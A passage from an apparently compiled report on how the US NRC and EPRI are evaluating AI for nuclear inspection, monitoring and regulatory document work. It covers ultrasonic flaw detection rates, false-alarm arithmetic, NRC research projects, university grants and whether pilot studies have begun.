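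Box found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40. With so few flaws the result is uncertain, and the team gave a 95% range of about 81% to 99%. Precision, the share of graded marks that were correct, was 0.44, so more than half of the graded marks, roughly 47, were false. The team also reported a "false call probability" of 44%, which is a different measure. These figures leave out repeated marks on the same flaw, which an inspector would still have to sort out. In one sample output, five of the six marks corresponded to two flaws.

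Elen's *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* reported that a newer version, supplied in mid-2025, found every flaw but made more false calls. A system can easily find more flaws by marking more of the scan, so a detection rate means little without the number of false calls.

EPRI carried out its most informative study at a working US plant in early 2022, with support from industry. The NRC did not fund or run it. *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022) describes a model that analyzes scans of head penetrations, the tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. The model was trained on scans from retired reactor lids, new lids and mock-ups. The only cracks in these scans ran along the tubes, so developers added virtual flaws to represent cracks running around them.

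The team first ran the model on scans from the plant's previous outage. It flagged about 5% of the data, partly because of a harmless feature at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained it on site with three files from that outage, checked that it still detected known flaws, and reduced the flagged share to 2%. It then applied the model to new scans of 78 penetrations, while the plant's usual contractor did the official inspection separately. Analysts using the AI had to review 463 feet of data instead of 4.4 miles, and they reached the same results as the contractor. About 56% of the flags marked weld or mechanical features that a person should check, and about 13% had no visible cause.

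The trial is good evidence that the software saves work. Reviewing the older scans took four hours, compared with an estimated three days without AI. The trial is weaker evidence of how well the software detects cracks, because its results were compared with another team's reading of the same scans. The trial would not have revealed a crack that both the software and the other team missed.

EPRI tested detection separately on specimens with known flaws, using more than five times the data of a normal qualification exam. The specimens had large and small cracks in several directions, on the inner and outer surfaces. The model flagged between 13% and 59% of the data, including every flawed region. EPRI attributed these percentages to the large number of flaws in the specimens. In another test, on scans from a US plant where inspectors had repeatedly missed or misjudged cracks, the model flagged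 13% of the data, including every flawed region.

EPRI shares work of this kind at an annual public exchange with the NRC. *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis* (Seuaciuc-Osorio, 2025), presented in January 2025, described a model for two large structures around the reactor core. Seuaciuc-Osorio reported good detection but said the model needed to get better at distinguishing small flaws from the shape of the part. The agenda for the following year's exchange put EPRI's AI talks beside those of the NRC's own contractors (NRC, 2026), which gives NRC staff a second source to compare with EPRI's. The two sides have mostly studied different components, though, and in 2025 Elen still listed models for head penetrations as future work.

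### What false alarms mean for human review

Most of a model's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a scan has 10,000 segments, 10 of which contain flaws, and that the model finds 90% of the flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the sound segments. It would then raise 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
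|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed segments | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound segments | About 200 | About 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All segments | About 209 | About 9,791 | 10,000 |

Only about 4% of the flags mark real flaws, so an inspector would see about 22 false alarms for each true one and might start to dismiss flags too quickly. Flagging still saves a lot of time, because the inspector has 209 segments to check instead of 10,000.

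The more serious problem is the tenth flaw, which the model did not flag. If inspectors look only at flagged segments, they will miss it. They would formally make every decision, but in practice they would be accepting the model's classification of 98% of the scan as sound. If they check every segment, they may find the flaw, but they lose most of the time saved. The developer could also make the model more sensitive. Flagging 5% of the sound segments would produce about 500 false alarms, which might be acceptable if the last flaw were found.

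The illustration also shows why results from mock-ups and plants can differ so much. Laboratory specimens contain many flaws, so a larger share of the model's flags is correct. The same model would probably have much lower precision on real welds, where flaws are rare.

To guard against missed flaws, EPRI proposed a qualification exam in which examiners would first check that the software had flagged every flawed region in the test specimens. If it had missed one, the procedure would fail before an inspector took part. The developer would also have to freeze the model, because a later change would invalidate the result. Retraining the model on site, which helped in EPRI's trial, would therefore require the plant to qualify the new version. A perfect score would cover only the kinds of flaw in the specimens.

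### Plant use in 2026

On 3 June 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. Trueflaw and EPRI developed the system. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) reports that it found every flaw in a blind test, and that all the analysts who took the test with it passed. During the first outage, analysts distrusted the software and checked all the data themselves. They came to trust it within several days, and the plant relied on it from the start of the second outage. The blind test is better evidence of reliability than a few days without a miss, which show little because cracks are so rare.

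The approval came from Sweden's system and does not bind the NRC. EPRI said in 2025 that the technique was available for use, but its US trials ran alongside the official inspections. In January 2026, EPRI was still presenting to the NRC on the development of a qualification protocol.

Monitoring software needs no such exam when it only advises staff about equipment unrelated to safety. At the May 2026 meeting, the company Metroscope described a power plant that was losing 6 megawatts of output. Metroscope's software traced the loss to steam drain valves left open after start-up, and operators recovered the output. The company had also demonstrated diagnostics on an auxiliary system at a US boiling water reactor. Idaho National Laboratory presented ALARM, a method meant to detect anomalies in many kinds of equipment with little adjustment for each site. The NRC only received information from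 these speakers, and said in its summary, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), that it would use what it learned to support future research and guidance as needed.

Document assistants search or draft text rather than judge the condition of a pump or weld. According to EPRI's list of milestones, its pilot assistant could answer questions from EPRI documents by early 2026 and had a module for operating experience. Another EPRI project transcribes recorded interviews with experienced workers so that others can search them by equipment or incident. VIPER combines the two kinds of tool, using a language model to explain a diagnosis that other models made from sensor data.

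Idaho National Laboratory's work with Microsoft is also about documents. In July 2025 the laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to assemble the engineering and safety analysis reports that developers need for construction permits and operating licences. People would still check and correct the drafts. NRC reviewers could catch an error that remained in an application, but only the plant's own staff would be in a position to notice a false reading from its monitoring software.

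## Future-focused projects and university grants

The NRC starts some of its AI research before any company has asked for a review. It pays for this research through its Future-Focused Research program, which funds ideas from NRC staff, and through grants to universities.

### How a future-focused project starts

An NRC licensing office that needs research can send the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research a formal work request, such as a "user need". Future-focused projects do not need another office to request the work or have a use for the results. According to NRC (2021) slides on the program, anyone in the agency may propose an idea. Advisors recommend projects, and senior managers in the research office choose among them. They consider how much the work would help the agency, whether it could draw on resources elsewhere, and whether researchers would find it attractive.

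The NRC modelled the program on the discretionary research funds of the national laboratories and wanted it to include risky ideas. The program addresses needs that are three or more years away. Each project receives its full funding at the start.

The NRC calls the program "modest" on its page *W12 Future-Focused Research* and counts eighteen projects in the first three years. The NRC's descriptions do not give a typical project budget or length, but the cybersecurity project described below took about 20 months.

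A licensing office is supposed to take over a successful project through a user need, moving it out of the program. The NRC's first digital twin project, which began in fiscal year 2020, continued as ordinary research. A project can also succeed by showing that a supposed problem needs no further attention. The arrangement's weakness is that no office has promised to use the results.

The NRC received many more AI proposals in the fiscal year 2022 round and acknowledged a "general bias" towards choosing them. It picked three that year, and its web page on industry's use of AI still gave them as its examples in November 2026.

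### Machine learning for inspection planning

The first project began with the pandemic in mind and was meant to determine which visits should come first if inspectors could not make all their usual ones. The original idea was to predict plants' "safety behavior" in the way that retailers predict customers' preferences.

The finished project was narrower. According to Valentin's *Machine Learning Future Focused Research (FFR) Project Closeout* (2024), it tested whether off-the-shelf software could find "safety clusters", groups of incidents in which equipment failed in similar ways for similar reasons. It used the NRC's reactor safety inspection findings from 1998 to 2022. NRC researchers and oversight staff worked with a contractor, which Valentin did not name.

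The contractor's team described the method in interim slides. *Prioritizing Inspections using ML* (Mishkin, Vasquez and colleagues, 2023) used the BERTopic tool. A language model turns the text of each finding into a list of numbers, so findings with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program groups findings whose numbers are close together, without anyone defining the groups in advance, and a third picks keywords to label each group.

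One version produced 63 groups from 14,937 findings. Some made obvious sense, such as one of 1,179 findings about fire hazards and another of 151 about flooding. But the software left 5,325 findings, more than a third, ungrouped. The team could have assigned each of these to its most probable group, but that would probably have made the groups less coherent. The team's estimates for repeating the final experiments add up to only about $230 of cloud computing.

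The team had no correct set of clusters to compare its results against. It intended to look for clusters that made sense to subject experts, which is a reasonable start but does not show that the clusters would improve an inspection plan. The size of a cluster also depends on what inspectors look for. A large cluster on fire hazards may mean that plants store combustible material carelessly, or that inspectors check for it often.

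Valentin reported that some algorithms summarised findings well enough to save oversight staff work, and that machine learning had "potential" to identify safety clusters but needed more analysis before anyone could judge its practicality. Valentin called the study a seed for later research, and the NRC has not announced any use of the method to decide which plants to inspect.

### AI and the cybersecurity state of a plant

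For the second project, the NRC hired Purdue University, which has a small, fully digital research reactor called PUR-1. The project examined whether AI could tell from a reactor's data that something was wrong, and whether the cause was a cyber event. In earlier studies, researchers had typically trained their models on simulations, so using data from a real reactor was a useful step forward.

Chatzidakis, Theos and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity States Using Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, recorded 78 signals from the reactor's instruments and computer network in one normal state and 13 abnormal ones. The team compared five standard algorithms and chose random forest, which uses the votes of many decision trees. It then combined three such models, each making one yes-or-no classification. The first separated normal from abnormal states, and the others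 helped narrow down the kind of event.

The team scored the models with F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real events the model finds. On data from the original experiments, the first model scored 99.7% and the other two 100%. On new data, with events that were not in the original set, the three models scored 86%, 100% and 34%. The third model raised 5,981 false alarms.

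The results on the new data are the better guide to how the models would perform at a plant. The first scores may be too high because the team cut its recordings into 20-second examples that each started one second after the last, which made neighbouring examples almost identical. If the team split them at random into training and test sets, the test set would have contained near copies of the training examples.

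The team had also recorded data on different days, and some models learned to recognise the day, from details such as room temperature, instead of the event. These models appeared to perform well. The researchers caught the mistake only because they could inspect the structure of the decision trees and see which signals the models used. They missed it in the algorithms they could not inspect this way. The case supports the NRC's interest in explainability, because a reviewer who saw only the test scores would have had no reason to object.

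Chatzidakis and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They had tested few kinds of event and had not included explicit equipment malfunctions, so they could not say how well the models would distinguish an attack from a broken component. Their study used 78 signals, while a power plant has thousands. An AI monitoring tool could itself become a new target for attackers. There is also no agreed standard for how well such a system must perform at a nuclear facility.

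The report did not change any NRC guidance. In November 2024, five months after the report came out, the NRC's *Characterizing Nuclear Cybersecurity Using AI/ML* still listed the effect on regulations and guidance as future work.

Staff from EPRI, Purdue and the NRC wrote the report together and drew joint conclusions about how well the method worked. The EPRI MOU bars the NRC and EPRI from drawing joint conclusions from shared data. That rule may not have applied here, because the NRC commissioned the study from Purdue under a contract, and the conclusions concern the technology, not what the NRC should require. But if the NRC later writes guidance on such systems, it will start from evidence that an industry-funded body helped interpret.

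### Language models for regulatory documents

NRC staff did the third project without a laboratory or university partner. In *Application of Natural Language Processing to NRC Regulatory Documents*, Hathaway (2024) tried three ways to help reviewers navigate regulations and guides.

The simplest was a set of rules for recognising citations. A reference to one regulation can take several forms, such as "10 CFR 50" or "Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations Part 50", and the rules give them all the same label. Hathaway applied the rules to the NRC's regulatory guides and mapped which guides cite which documents. The most frequent citations concerned backfitting, the NRC's policy on imposing new requirements on existing plants.

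The second tool was meant to suggest which guides matter for an incoming application. It gives every word in a guide a weight:

weight = (times the word appears ÷ words in the guide) × log(number of guides ÷ guides containing the word)

Suppose there are 400 guides, and one of them contains "feedwater" 20 times and "test" 40 times. "Feedwater" occurs in only 8 of the guides, while "test" occurs in 300. "Feedwater" then gets almost seven times the weight of "test", although it appears half as often in this guide, because it better distinguishes the guide from the others. The tool weights the words of the application in the same way and ranks the guides by how closely their weights match the application's.

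In one trial, the method matched a document of about 30 pages on steam and power conversion to a guide on testing condensate and feedwater systems, a sensible match. It matched a longer document on the nuclear design of a reactor to a guide on control rod accidents. Hathaway thought choosing one best guide for such a wide-ranging document might be difficult, and suggested splitting applications into smaller pieces. Few applications rely on a single guide, so it was hard to find test cases with a clear right answer, and Hathaway gave no overall accuracy rate. The method also ignores word order, so it would treat "the pump failed after the valve opened" and "the valve failed after the pump opened" as the same sentence.

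Neural language models can use context, so the third task was to train one on NRC text. Hathaway used BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, and split the agency's regulations into 4,545 passages. The training software hid some of the words, and BERT learned to predict them. Given a passage with a gap after "special nuclear", the trained model correctly ranked "material" first, with a probability of 74%. This was not a demanding test, because the full phrase appears elsewhere in the passage. The model could read only about a page of text at a time, and regulations are full of section numbers that are hard to predict. By the time the project closed in December 2024, much more capable language models were widely available. Hathaway presented this task mainly as a way for staff to learn how such models work.

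The citation finder is the only product of the three projects with a documented use at the NRC. Staff used it in a "regulatory readiness assessment" to link guides to the regulations behind them, so that if a new technology did not fit a guide, they could check the underlying rule. Hathaway did not say which assessment this was, though the description resembles the 2024 review of whether NRC rules can accommodate AI. Several NRC branches also expressed interest in the techniques. The citation finder is the least sophisticated of the tools, and it may have been used first because reviewers need only seconds to check a citation it marks.

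The NRC has since begun related work with the French and German nuclear safety organisations ASNR and GRS. According to the NRC, the three are developing a framework for using language software in nuclear oversight. In the US case study, the software classifies narrative reports of plant events, and experts make the final judgment.

### Grants to universities

Universities can also receive NRC money through the University Nuclear Leadership Program, which Congress funds. According to the NRC's *TH26 Mission Related Research Projects* page, the program's research grants are meant to prepare the NRC for future technical problems and encourage people to work in the nuclear field. The NRC funded the Purdue cybersecurity project by contract instead and chose its subject, whereas grant applicants propose their own research.

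In 2022 the NRC awarded 20 research grants worth almost $10 million from a $16 million program budget. ExecutiveGov's *20 Nuclear Energy R&D Proposals to Get NRC Grants* reported that the winners were chosen from 89 peer-reviewed proposals and that each would receive close to $500,000. Three of the 20 used machine learning or other data science, according to the NRC project plan, which does not name them. At that size, the three grants would have totaled about $1.5 million, and AI may have been only part of the work.

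GrantExec, a website that lists funding opportunities, shows a fiscal year 2025 call for research proposals with a ceiling of $500,000. Public notices do not clearly show the total that the NRC awarded in 2025, the program's 2026 funding, or the number of AI grants in either year.

The NRC had reason to worry that universities would propose AI projects of little use to a regulator. A researcher can publish a better fault-detection algorithm without asking what evidence would satisfy a safety reviewer, and journals are more likely to reward the algorithm than work on that question. Besides explaining its needs to faculty, the agency planned to monitor projects and use their results in its AI rules and guidance.

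Talking to faculty should help with the choice of topics, but it does not ensure that anyone at the NRC will use the results. Future-focused projects have the same difficulty. Grant applicants choose their own questions, so they may notice a problem that neither the NRC nor industry has thought to study. The agency would lose some of that benefit if it funded only work on its existing list.

### Have the pilot studies begun?

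It is unclear whether the NRC has started testing in its planned pilots with industry, which was due to begin in July 2025.

The NRC's seventh AI workshop, on 15 September 2026, was the most likely place for news. In its meeting notice, the NRC promised updates on regulatory readiness and research, with speakers from licensees, reactor developers and universities. Most of the agenda was undecided a month beforehand. Afterwards, the NRC said on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that the workshop had covered AI uses inside the agency and progress on "regulatory and technical considerations". It did not mention pilots with industry in that summary or among its other achievements.

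The closest known work to a pilot is a "tabletop" exercise, which works through a case without installing anything at a plant. The NRC ran it with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories to examine the safety analysis of a condition-monitoring system based on machine learning. Speakers from all three presented the work at the September 2025 workshop and a draft report at a symposium in March 2026, according to NRC agendas. The NRC may count the exercise as a pilot, since the project plan names national laboratories among the possible partners for pilots. However, the listed speakers included nobody from a plant operator or reactor developer. NRC staff can practise asking for evidence in such an exercise, but they learn less about what a company would be able or willing to provide.

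At the March 2026 symposium, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association) and the utility Southern Company described lessons from an industry pilot of RegCheckr, an AI tool. The agenda does not list the pilot as a joint test with the NRC.

If testing with companies had not started by December 2026, fewer than ten months remained to choose a case, run it and learn from it before the plan expires.
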